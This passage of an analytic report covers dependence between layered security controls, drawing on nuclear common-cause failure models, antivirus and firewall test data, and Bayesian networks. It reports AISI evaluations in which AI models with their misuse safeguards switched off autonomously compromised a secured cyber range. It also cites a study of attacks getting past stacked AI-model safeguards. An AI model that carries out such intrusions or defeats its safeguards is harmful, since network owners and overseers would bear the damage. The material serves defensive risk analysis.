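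That was in April 2026. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

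AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attack on a similar company could therefore fail even though these test attacks succeeded. All twelve runs succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and every run was against the same network.

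Success across a long attack can change this abruptly because every step must succeed. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability 96.3%, independently, it completes all of them 30% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it does so 94% of the time. Broader tests of the same models show a more gradual improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success on a set of multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges to find unknown flaws in real systems, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any at the highest level. The size of the jump therefore depends on how difficult the target is for each model.

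On the AISI range, attackers with the older model would almost never get through every control, while attackers with either newer model almost always would. The chance of breach for a network like this, which is well secured but has no security team watching it, would be roughly the share of attackers who have a model like GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards. Multiplying the controls' average failure rates would not capture this dependence on the attacker's model.

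That share is probably still small. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's observation that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September but exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access. But the share could grow quickly. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, though it cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability. In the table above, increasing the skilled share from 1% to 10% raises the chance of breach from 0.5% to 5.1%, with the company's controls unchanged.

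Faster attacks are also more likely to finish before anyone notices them. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If a company's defenders needed ten days on average to notice an intruder, a 15.4-hour attack would have a 94% chance of finishing unnoticed, according to Lohn's formula.

### Attackers who adapt

All these calculations take the mix of attackers and methods as given. Some security experts object that probability cannot describe deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the probabilities describe the defender's uncertainty about what attackers will do, even though the attackers may know exactly what they intend. They concede that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government, while forecasts of mass vandalism can draw on plenty of records.

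Attackers also respond to the defenses, which is a more serious difficulty. Louis Anthony Cox made this argument in 2008 against the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which US agencies used to set priorities for protection against terrorism. The formula ignores correlations among the three quantities. It also treats the threat as a fixed number, although intelligent attackers change their plans as they learn about the target. The example of deceivers and exploiters similarly assumes that each attacker keeps to one method. An attacker who can switch methods will deceive staff to get past the login check and then exploit a flaw in the firewall, succeeding with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. This is fifteen times the specialists' 0.6%.

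Gerald Brown and Cox added in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even a perfectly calibrated defender can misjudge an attack's chance of success, because the attacker acts on different information. Suppose a company has ten possible ways in and correctly believes that each has an independent 5% chance of being open. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds 5% of the time, but an attacker who can scout all ten first finds an open one about 40% of the time.

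In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks offered a way to keep using probabilities when an attacker responds to defenses. The defender models what the attacker would do in response to each possible defense. Because the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims, resources or beliefs, the analysis assigns probability distributions to them. A computer repeatedly draws a set of values from these distributions and finds the attacker's best choice for each set. The proportion of draws in which a choice is best becomes its probability. The defender then selects the defense with the best expected result. Unlike standard game theory, this method does not require both sides to know each other's aims and beliefs.

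Suppose an attack costs $200,000 and succeeds 9% of the time by one route and 6% by another. The defender thinks the files could be worth anything from nothing to $10 million to the attacker, with every value equally likely. The first route is profitable if the files are worth more than $2.2 million, so the chance of an attack is 78% and the chance of breach is 7%. Now the company strengthens its defenses on that route and cuts the success rate there to 3%. If the analyst assumes the attacker's behavior won't change, the estimated chance of breach falls to 2.3%. But an attacker who responds to the new control will switch to the second route if the files are worth more than $3.3 million, and otherwise won't attack. The chance of an attack then falls to 67%, and the chance of breach falls only to 4%.

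An analyst using this method still has to treat the attacker's skill as a common cause. Each draw should use the same skill level for every layer the attacker faces, because drawing a separate level for each layer would bring back the independence assumption.

The disagreement is fairly narrow, because Cox rejected fixed attack probabilities but still recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response. Brown and Cox favored defenses that work tolerably well across many possible attacker beliefs. Adversarial risk analysis can incorporate uncertainty about what the attacker knows, but its results depend heavily on the distributions the defender chooses, and it cannot compare attacks that the defender has not imagined. In the AISI range, the models found routes that nobody had planted in a network whose design the NCSC had reviewed, which suggests how serious that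 gap can be. A company can make a rough allowance for it by reserving some probability for an attacker who can beat every layer of the kind it uses. If it reserves 1%, adding more layers of that kind cannot bring its estimated chance of breach below 1%.

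## Common-cause failure factors from reliability engineering

Nuclear engineers have long allowed for the chance that a single event disables every backup at once. Reactors have several of each critical pump, valve and emergency generator, so that the plant stays safe if one fails. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities gives a very small probability that every component doing the same job fails, but one bad batch of parts or one wrong maintenance procedure can disable the whole set. Risk analysts at power plants and at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore add a term for shared failures and estimate its size from records of past failures.

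### The beta factor model

The simplest version uses a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its companions. If each component fails with probability q, the shared part of that probability is βq and the component's own part is (1 − β)q. All n components fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail on its own at the same time:

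P(all n fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If this model applies to security layers that each fail in 1% of campaigns, and β is 10%, each layer fails from a shared cause in 0.1% of campaigns and from its own causes in 0.9%.

| Layers | Product rule | Beta factor model | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 11 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% | about 100,000 |

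The second layer makes a breach about nine times less likely, but the third reduces the chance by only another 7%, and adding more layers can never bring it below 0.1%. Halving β from 10% to 5% would cut the chance of a breach with two layers to 0.059%. When failures are rare, β for two layers nearly equals the correlation ρ between their failures, which is 0.099 here.

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's own analysts, notes that plant owners have mostly replaced the beta factor with more detailed models. It still recommends the beta factor where data are scarce or a simple approach is good enough.

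### Causes that disable only some components

The beta factor model has no place for a cause that disables two pumps out of three. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. With three pumps, β becomes the probability that the cause of one pump's failure also disables at least one other, and γ is the probability that a cause shared by two pumps also disables the third. A pump then fails alone with probability (1 − β)q, together with one particular companion with probability ½β(1 − γ)q, and together with both with probability βγq. All three can fail separately, as a pair plus a single failure, or from one cause:

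P(all three fail) ≈ ((1 − β)q)³ + 3 × (1 − β)q × ½β(1 − γ)q + βγq

With q at 1%, β at 10% and γ at 50%, this comes to 0.051%, about half the beta factor model's result. Most of the reduction comes from the causes that now leave one pump working.

The Greek-letter parameters are hard to estimate directly, so analysts usually calculate them from alpha factors, which they can estimate by counting failure events. In a group of m components, αk is the share of failure events that disable exactly k of them. If 100 events in groups of three include 97 single failures, two double failures and one triple failure, then α1 is 97%, α2 is 2% and α3 is 1%. For three components tested at staggered times, the NRC's formulas give β = α2 + α3 and γ = α3 / (α2 + α3).

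The NRC uses alpha factors in its own plant models, and its handbook works through a case with three emergency diesel generators. Each has a 2.68% chance of failing to keep running, and the alpha factors are 98.6%, 1.1% and 0.35%. (They sum to slightly more than 100% because they are averages of separate distributions.) These give a 0.0123% chance that all three fail, while the product rule gives 0.0019%, so the overstatement factor is 6.4. Common causes account for 85% of the chance that all three fail, even though they cause fewer than 2% of failure events.

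The handbook also recalculates the risk after one generator has failed. The chance that common causes disable the other two is then 0.39%, about 37 times the common-cause figure before the failure. Analysts may not use a later successful test of the other two to lower this figure. The NRC reasons that the fault behind the first failure, such as poor maintenance, had a small chance of affecting the others too, and that they would usually pass a test despite that chance.

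### Estimating the factors from failure records

The first alpha factors appeared in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998), and Idaho National Laboratory has updated them periodically for the NRC. Plants report their equipment failures, and the laboratory searches the reports for components that failed together from a shared cause.

Few types of component have had enough shared failures to estimate alpha factors from counts alone. Analysts therefore start with a prior, a distribution of plausible values drawn from a much larger set of failures, and adjust it to the component's own record. The adjustment can be tiny when that record contains few failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) found only five plants with at least two turbine-driven pumps in the system that supplies backup water to the steam generators.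 From 2006 to 2020, those pumps had no shared failures and at most one independent failure of each kind, so their alpha factors are practically the same as the prior. If a prior carries the weight of 50 failure events, one of them shared, a single new independent failure lowers the estimated proportion of shared failures from 2% to 1.96%.

Typical values are well below the 10% in the example. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts α2 at 1.07% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, or 3.47% counting only failures with environmental causes. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) cites a prior of 2.05% for pairs of components of all types, but gives 21.9% for failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris flooding into a water intake. The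 table uses these values as beta factors for two layers that each fail 1% of the time, as if each value applied to all of the layers' failures.

| Source of the value | β | Both layers fail | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps failing to start, all causes | 1.07% | 0.020% | 2.0 |
| Pairs of components, all types | 2.05% | 0.030% | 3.0 |
| Pumps failing to start, environmental causes | 3.47% | 0.044% | 4.4 |
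| Extreme environmental stress | 21.9% | 0.225% | 22.5 |

Even a β of 1% doubles the chance that both layers fail. The averages also hide large differences between causes, and the records don't distinguish causes well. Wishart and colleagues note that the database allows only one cause per failure, although most failures have several. In one case, the entry for a shared failure lists a construction or installation error as the cause, while the entries for the two components involved list an inadequate procedure. About a quarter of the alpha factors for specific causes are so uncertain that Wishart and colleagues would replace them with expert estimates.

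New data are also becoming scarce because shared failures at the plants have become rarer. Ma and colleagues count about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001 and about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. They expect this decline to make the factors increasingly hard to estimate.

### Modeling known dependencies separately

A common-cause factor covers only the shared causes that the model does not already include as separate entries. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) includes this rule in its definition of common cause failures.

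The current handbook applies this rule to a set of relief valves with a shared power supply. A model that omits the supply can account for its failure through the valves' common-cause factor. But if someone has disabled the supply by mistake and the analyst wants to know how much that mattered, the handbook advises adding the supply to the model. Ma and colleagues recommend the same for digital control systems, because one failure can disable many components that do different jobs. The failure of a security team's identity provider or management console can have a similar effect.

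Suppose that, for the two layers with a β of 10%, half of the 0.1% shared part comes from intruders who take over the identity provider. Applying the rule, the analyst enters 0.05% for the identity provider, leaves 0.05% for all other shared causes, and again gets a joint failure probability of 0.108%. If the analyst forgot to reduce the factor, the result would be 0.158%. With the separate entry, the analyst can also estimate something that a single β would not allow, which is that moving one layer to a different login system would lower the joint failure probability to about 0.06%.

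Wishart and colleagues want to move extreme environmental stress out of the factors for the same reason. Present models treat these failures as random faults that could coincide with any emergency, but a particular storm or surge of debris causes both the emergency and the failures. Wishart and colleagues would model the storm, then the chance that each component fails in it. An attack on a company is more like the storm than a worn-out pump, which supports modeling different kinds of attacker explicitly.

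### Estimates that may be too high

The NRC recently concluded that some of its common-cause estimates are too high for sites with two reactors where one reactor's generators can supply the other. Some plant models treated both reactors' generators as a single group and applied the usual alpha factors, although those factors come from records of shared failures within one reactor. For *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, NRC staff reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found ten that had affected both reactors at a site. That is about 3%, though the handbook gives 10% for the same review.

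Until it has better data, the NRC tells analysts to multiply the alpha factors for shared failures across reactors by 0.1. For four generators at one site, this lowers the chance of a common cause disabling all four from 0.0046% to 0.00046%. The direction of the change is well supported, but its size is a judgment. The search could not detect cases in which one component failed at each reactor. Failures are also more strongly linked across reactors for some equipment, such as the strainers that keep debris out of cooling water, and the NRC suggests a multiplier of 0.2 or more for certain failures.

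Overlapping groups had inflated some estimates further. One plant's model placed its five diesel generators in seven overlapping groups, so the same shared cause could count several times. The NRC now wants one group for each reactor's generators at that plant.

The NRC's models leave out shared causes of failure that affect more than one system, such as a faulty type of circuit breaker installed throughout the plant, and the agency acknowledges that this understates the risk. Ma and colleagues used a separate prior for each type of component and obtained alpha factors 10 to 70% lower for pumps and generators, but up to twice as high for valves. The NRC planned to adopt such priors in its 2026 update.

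### What carries over to security

The nuclear values do not apply to security controls. Security has no comparable database of which controls failed, how often, and which others failed with them. Breach reports are a poor substitute because they describe campaigns in which every layer failed and leave out the many in which only one did. Counting failures from these reports would make nearly all of them look shared. Nuclear records have a milder version of this problem. Wishart and colleagues found that the cause was unknown for only two common-cause events but for about 438 independent failures, perhaps because analysts investigate shared failures more thoroughly.

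A company using its own data would have to observe about 150 failures of a layer, none of them shared, to be 95% confident that β is below 2%. If the layer fails in 1% of campaigns, that means about 15,000 campaigns.

Security layers are also less alike than redundant pumps, and the standard models assume that every component in a group has the same failure probability. Suppose a login check fails in 10% of campaigns and a firewall in 1%, and an analyst sets β to 10%. If 10% of the firewall's failures are shared, both controls fail in about 0.19% of campaigns. If 10% of the login check's failures are shared, those shared failures account for every firewall failure, and both controls fail in 1% of campaigns. The analyst has to state the probability of a shared failure directly or use a Bayesian network, which can give each shared cause its own variable and each control its own response to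 that cause.

A β estimated from last year's campaigns can be far too low even if the controls haven't changed, because attackers look for shared causes of failure, such as a login that gives access to every control.

The beta-factor model can also overestimate risk, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every layer. In the earlier example, where 5% of attackers are skilled, each layer fails in 8.75% of campaigns and two layers both fail in 3.4%. A β of 36% fits those figures. With ten layers, the model then predicts a 3.1% chance of breach, but the correct figure is 0.54%, because each extra layer still stops a fifth of the skilled attackers. The model's fixed minimum chance of breach is right for a stolen login that opens every layer, but too pessimistic for attacker skill.

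The structure of the estimate does carry over. A team can model the shared causes it knows about, such as the identity provider, and add a probability for those it has missed. The nuclear method of grouping components also works without failure data. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's guidelines on modeling common-cause failures, groups components that are likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A security team can group its controls the same way, using its list of what each control trusts. If one control in a group fails, the team should raise its estimate of the probability that the others will fail, even if they pass a test the next day.

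The NRC also asks its analysts to repeat a calculation with different values when a common-cause factor is uncertain, and security teams have more reason to do so. For a company with three layers that each fail in 10% of campaigns, a β of 2% gives a 0.29% chance of breach and a β of 20% gives 2.1%, compared with 0.1% from the product rule. Without data to choose between those β values, the company should report the whole range of breach probabilities.

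## Measured overlap between layered defenses

Laboratory tests provide some data on dependence. Researchers run several programs or products on the same inputs and record which inputs each one gets wrong. They can then calculate the overstatement factor from these records.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment used ordinary software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, as engineers assumed when they let several versions vote on each output. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all used the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to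 pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

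The tenfold excess understates the dependence between pairs, because a case in which eight versions fail counts once but contains 28 pairs of failing versions. Counted by pairs, there were 4,550 joint failures, about 36 times the roughly 128 that the product rule predicts. The ratio varied widely between pairs. Version 20 failed in all 323 cases where version 8 failed, about 1,070 times the predicted rate. Versions 3 and 12 failed together once, as the product rule predicts.

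About half of the faults involved two or more versions. One of these shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Shared teaching doesn't explain the pattern, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which is also the basis of Eckhardt and Lee's model.

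The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, most of the students had little work experience, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs, and that voting can still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Such experiments were long rare because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started running them again now that AI models can write many versions cheaply.

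### Antivirus engines on the same malware

Researchers at City University London applied the method to antivirus engines in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009). The study used 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers had collected in 2008. The scanning service VirusTotal ran each sample through 32 engines every day for up to 30 days. The engines looked for signatures, which are patterns found in known malware.

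Two further papers by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Diversity for Security* (2011) and *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (2012), analyze combinations of engines. Both exclude six engines that missed more than 10% of the daily tests, because bad engines would make combinations look more useful than they are. None of the other 26 engines caught every sample every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs and 1,353 of the 2,600 possible groups of three did. On average, a pair missed about a tenth as many tests as a single engine.

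A tenfold improvement is valuable, but it is less than independence would give. Bishop and colleagues sort the engines into bands by failure rate, which imply an average miss rate between 0.4% and 4.4%. If pairs miss a tenth as much, the average overstatement factor is at least 2 and could be more than 20. Joint failures came from a few difficult samples. The ten best engines missed almost nothing in the easiest three quarters of the samples, but they missed the hardest sample at least half the time.

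The benefit also depends on how many engines must raise an alarm before a file is blocked. The results above are for companies that block a file after a single alarm. If a company waits until two of the three engines agree, to avoid blocking harmless files, only 119 of the 2,600 groups catch all the malware tested. The researchers couldn't measure how many false alarms this would prevent, because they tested only malware.

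Gashi and colleagues also found that engines sometimes stopped detecting malware they had previously caught. One engine stopped detecting 586 samples, perhaps because its maker had deleted signatures that caused false alarms. In another case, two engines each missed the same sample on several days, but there was only one day when both missed it. A second engine can therefore help even when both engines miss the same sample at some point, provided they miss it on different days.

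The data have several weaknesses besides their age. Signatures are only one part of an antivirus product, and other parts might have caught some of the missed files. VirusTotal also passes samples to all the vendors, so their engines can improve together. Many of the samples were probably variants of the same malware, since 1,054 of them fell into just 81 families. There were therefore far fewer distinct tests than samples.

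### Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems

In 2012 and 2013, the testing company NSS Labs ran a similar comparison with network defenses. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) reports how 37 products from 24 vendors handled exploits, which are code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw. Some of the products were firewalls or intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic. The rest were endpoint products, which protect individual computers. NSS Labs tested the network products against up to 1,711 exploits and the endpoint products against 43.

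For each of 606 pairs of security products, Frei compared the share of exploits that both missed with the estimate from multiplying their miss rates. The estimate was too low for 554 pairs, by a factor of 6.1 on average. The factor was above 10 for 58 pairs, and the highest was 87. Only 19 pairs stopped every exploit. In NSS Labs' announcement, Frei said that ignoring correlation exaggerates the benefit of layering "by orders of magnitude", which fits the extreme pairs but not the typical one.

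Frei also published the number of exploits that got past one product, two products and so on, from which one can calculate the average for groups of three:

| Products | One misses | Two both miss | Overstatement factor | Three all miss | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, 2012 | 45.4% | 26.0% | 1.3 | 16.3% | 1.8 |
| Firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 1.06% | 1.4 | 0.23% | 4.2 |
| Intrusion prevention, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.77% | 2.6 | 0.20% | 14 |
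| Firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.87% | 5.8 | 0.57% | about 100 |

(These factors divide the average joint miss rate by the average product, so pairs with tiny predicted rates affect them less than they affect the 6.1.)

The 2013 firewalls had the lowest average miss rate and the largest factors. Adding a second firewall cut the miss rate from 4.0% to 0.87%, but adding a third cut it only to 0.57%, while the product rule predicts 0.006% for three. Eight exploits got past all nine firewalls in that test. The best single firewall missed 31, so running all nine in series would still have missed about a quarter as many exploits as the best one alone.

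The endpoint products have the smallest factors, but their failures were about as correlated as those of the 2013 firewalls, with a correlation of roughly 0.2 between two products in both groups. The endpoint factors are small because each product missed 45% of exploits, and two products with that miss rate can fail together at most 2.2 times as often as the product rule predicts.

Mixing two kinds of network product made little difference. An intrusion prevention system paired with a firewall had an average factor of 2.2 or 2.8, depending on the year of the firewall test, compared with 2.6 for two intrusion prevention systems. Frei's explanation is that most vendors have the same gaps because they rely on the same sources of information about threats and vulnerabilities. He could not compare endpoint products with network products because their tests had too few exploits in common, so the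 results omit the combination most likely to have different weaknesses.

NSS Labs tested only known exploits. Products that depend on the same public information may be more likely to fail together against an exploit for a flaw no vendor knows about, but the test cannot show how much more likely.

### Shared flaws and interference

Operating systems can share flaws too. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, examined 18 years of entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database for 11 operating systems. For several combinations, they found few vulnerabilities that affected more than one system. A company that runs two defenses on a well-chosen pair of systems can therefore avoid many shared flaws. To get an overstatement factor from a count of shared flaws, an analyst would also need to know how often attackers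 use each flaw and whether the same attack works on both systems.

The antivirus and firewall studies tested each product separately and combined the results afterward. This method assumes that products don't affect each other when they run together. Frei states that a pair of products cannot miss more than either product would miss alone. Sullivan and Locasto (2015), in *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, found that this assumption can be wrong. They ran two antivirus products at once on the same machine and gave them harmless standard test files that antivirus products are supposed to treat as malware.

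Running the products together caused a failure to detect the file in 5.4% of tests and a failure to protect against it in 24.7%. Sullivan and Locasto also report an "absolute protection failure" in 10.8% of tests, which presumably means that neither product stopped the file. The study is a two-page poster about one pair of products, so the percentages are weak evidence about other pairs. They do show that a second layer can weaken the first, which comparing separate test results would not reveal. Two firewalls on separate machines are less likely to interfere with each other than two programs that both try to open the same file.

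### Three meanings of overlap

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a study of the safeguards around AI models, distinguishes three ways two defenses can overlap. Both may fail on the same input, as when one exploit gets past two firewalls. An attacker may be able to reach the same goal past either one by designing a different attack for each. Or both may be beaten by an attacker who targets the whole stack and has to get through every layer in turn.

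Suppose an attacker has 100 possible targets. For 60 of them, the attacker can design one exploit that gets past the first firewall alone and a different one that gets past the second alone. If each firewall blocks every exploit designed for the other, the two never fail on the same input in this test. An attacker who faces both might still find a third kind of exploit that gets past both firewalls for, say, 20 targets. Neither the complete overlap in targets nor the absence of shared failures would have revealed those 20.

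The two-layer formula with correlation ρ applies only to failures on the same input. If ρ comes from tests in which the attacker designed a new attack for each layer, the formula doesn't give the chance that one attack beats both. Even a ρ measured on the same inputs may not predict how the whole stack performs, because one layer can change what the next one receives, and an attacker can search for inputs that beat both.

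Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards. Failures in two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had failures measurably more correlated than that. Estimates built from separate tests of the safeguards were lower than the measured rate at which attacks got through the whole stack in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

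Knight and Leveson, the City researchers and NSS Labs measured failures on the same input. Garcia and colleagues' counts are closer to the second meaning, since a flaw in two operating systems may need a different exploit for each. Sullivan and Locasto tested an assembled pair, but without an attacker. In AISI's cyber ranges, attackers faced a whole network. Those results give the success rate of the complete attack, but the overstatement factor can't be calculated without each control's marginal failure probability.

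The difference matters most when attackers can choose which exploits to use. An exploit picked at random from the 2013 test had a 0.47% chance of getting past all nine firewalls, but an attacker who knew which eight exploits could do so would have succeeded every time.

### What the tests imply for controls inside a company

Inside a company, the layers are more likely to be a login check, monitoring and segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot freely reach the others. None of these studies measured how often those three fail together. The closest evidence comes from pairs of network products that inspect the same traffic for known attacks. A team with such a pair has good reason to use an overstatement factor of about 1.5 to 6 instead of 1, and to expect a much larger factor if it adds a third product of the same kind.

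For the other controls, the right factor could be lower because they examine different things. An exploit that gets past a firewall doesn't help an attacker guess a password, for example. The factor could also be higher, because a company's controls often share an identity provider, administrators or a configuration tool, and the products in these tests didn't. The tests also used fixed sets of exploits and malware, so they leave out the dependence that comes from differences in attackers' skill. An analyst who applies the measured NSS Labs factors to a login check and a data cap is therefore guessing.

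The units also differ, because NSS Labs' rates are per exploit and a campaign may use many. For two average 2013 firewalls, the measured joint miss rate of 0.87% implies a 58% chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen exploits would get past both. The product rule gives 14%. The overstatement factor for the campaign is therefore about 4 instead of 5.8, and it keeps shrinking as the attacker tries more exploits, because both probabilities approach 100%.

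Companies often lack good failure rates even for single controls. For *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, an insurer-sponsored study, Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues (2016) reviewed the literature and interviewed security and insurance professionals. They found little scientific evidence of clear ways to measure a control's effectiveness. They also called for research that accounts for how controls depend on each other, including how effectiveness changes when some controls are absent.

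A company can collect some of this evidence itself by running the same simulated attacks against every layer. If the login check stops an attack, the testers should start again from inside the network to see whether segmentation and monitoring would have stopped it too. They should also run some attacks from start to finish, because layers can behave differently in combination.

Such tests can reveal strong dependence fairly quickly, but they can rarely establish independence. Suppose three layers each fail in 10% of tests, so the product rule gives a joint failure probability of 0.1%. If the company runs 300 tests and the three never fail together, it can be 95% confident only that the joint probability is below 1%, which still allows an overstatement factor of 10. The problem is worse for more reliable layers. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification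 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A company with strong controls must therefore base much of its estimate on a model of what could make them fail together.

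## Bayesian networks for dependent controls

A Bayesian network is one way to build such a model. It is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables, such as whether an intruder controls the identity provider and whether each control fails. An arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second, so the identity provider would be a parent of every control that accepts its logins. Each node's probability distribution depends only on its parents, and a conditional probability table lists the node's probabilities for every combination of their states. A node with no parents is called a root, and its table is a single set of probabilities.

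Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of states. Fernández-Martínez, Siddiqui and Daza (2026), in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems*, give the rule:

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

The chain rule has the same form, but it conditions each variable on all the earlier ones. A Bayesian network conditions each one only on its parents, so every missing arrow is an assumption of conditional independence. An identity provider and three controls have 16 possible combinations of states, so an analyst who assumed nothing would have to estimate 15 probabilities. If the only arrows run from the provider to the controls, seven are enough: one for the provider and two for each control.

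An analyst who leaves out the arrows between the controls assumes that the controls are independent once their common parent is known. If the team doesn't know whether an intruder controls the provider, a firewall failure is evidence of one and therefore a reason to worry about the data cap. Once the team knows, the failure adds no information about the cap. The assumption is wrong if the controls share some other cause of failure, such as a configuration tool, or if the failure of one disables another. The analyst then has to add a node or an arrow.

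### Three controls that share an identity provider

Suppose an intruder takes over the identity provider in 2% of campaigns. Each of three controls fails in 90% of those campaigns and in 10% of the others. In 10,000 campaigns, the expected numbers are:

| | Intruder controls provider | Provider is safe | All campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| First control fails | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
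| First two fail | 162 | 98 | 260 |
| All three fail | 146 | 10 | 156 |

As with ordinary and skilled attackers, multiplying the controls' failure probabilities gives the correct joint probability in each of the first two columns but not in the last, which mixes the two kinds of campaign. Each control there has a marginal failure probability of 11.6%, so multiplying gives a 1.35% chance that two controls fail together and a 0.156% chance that three do. The correct figures are 2.6% and 1.56%, which are 1.9 and 10 times as high.

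The network also shows which improvements would help most. Halving the everyday failure rate of all three controls, from 10% to 5%, lowers the chance that all three fail only from 1.56% to 1.47%, whereas the product rule would predict a fivefold reduction. Halving the chance that an intruder takes over the provider lowers the chance that all three fail from 1.56% to 0.83%.

### Reasoning backward from a failure

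The same tables can be used to work out causes from effects. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an intruder controls the provider once a control has failed:

P(intruder | failure) = P(failure | intruder) × P(intruder) / P(failure)

The result is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.116 = 15.5%, which matches the 180 of 1,160 campaigns in the table. A second failure raises the chance to 62%, and a third to 94%. The second control therefore fails in 22% of the campaigns that get past the first, and the third fails in 60% of those that get past the first two.

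A control that holds is evidence against an intruder in the provider. In this example, a control is nine times as likely to fail with an intruder as without one, and nine times as likely to hold without an intruder as with one. If one control fails and another holds in the same campaign, the chance of an intruder therefore returns to exactly 2%. A team that counts only the failures will suspect the provider too often.

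A failure can also have several possible causes. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns, regardless of what happens to the provider, the firewall has a wrong rule. The firewall now has two parents, and its table has four rows:

| Intruder controls provider | Wrong rule | Firewall fails |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 55% |
| Yes | No | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | 95% |

When the firewall fails, the chance of an intruder in the provider is 13.1%. If the team then finds a wrong rule, the chance drops to 3.4%, because the wrong rule is enough to explain the failure. Fernández-Martínez and colleagues call this "explaining away". The intruder and the wrong rule are independent causes, but they become dependent once the team knows that the firewall failed. The chance of an intruder is still above 2%, so finding the wrong rule doesn't fully clear the provider of suspicion.

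Portinale and Bobbio (2013) use backward reasoning to diagnose an industrial controller with three redundant channels and a voter, a device that takes the majority of their outputs. When the controller fails, the probability that a given processor has failed rises from 17.5% to 38.4%, while the probability for the voter rises from 2.6% to 11.8%. A processor is still more likely to have failed than the voter, but the voter's probability rises by a larger factor because its failure alone stops the controller.

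### Fault trees and beta factors as networks

Portinale and Bobbio start from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur for the failure above it to occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. To turn the tree into a Bayesian network, they make each component a root node and each gate a node whose probability table contains only 0% and 100%. A component that appears in several places in the tree becomes a single root node.

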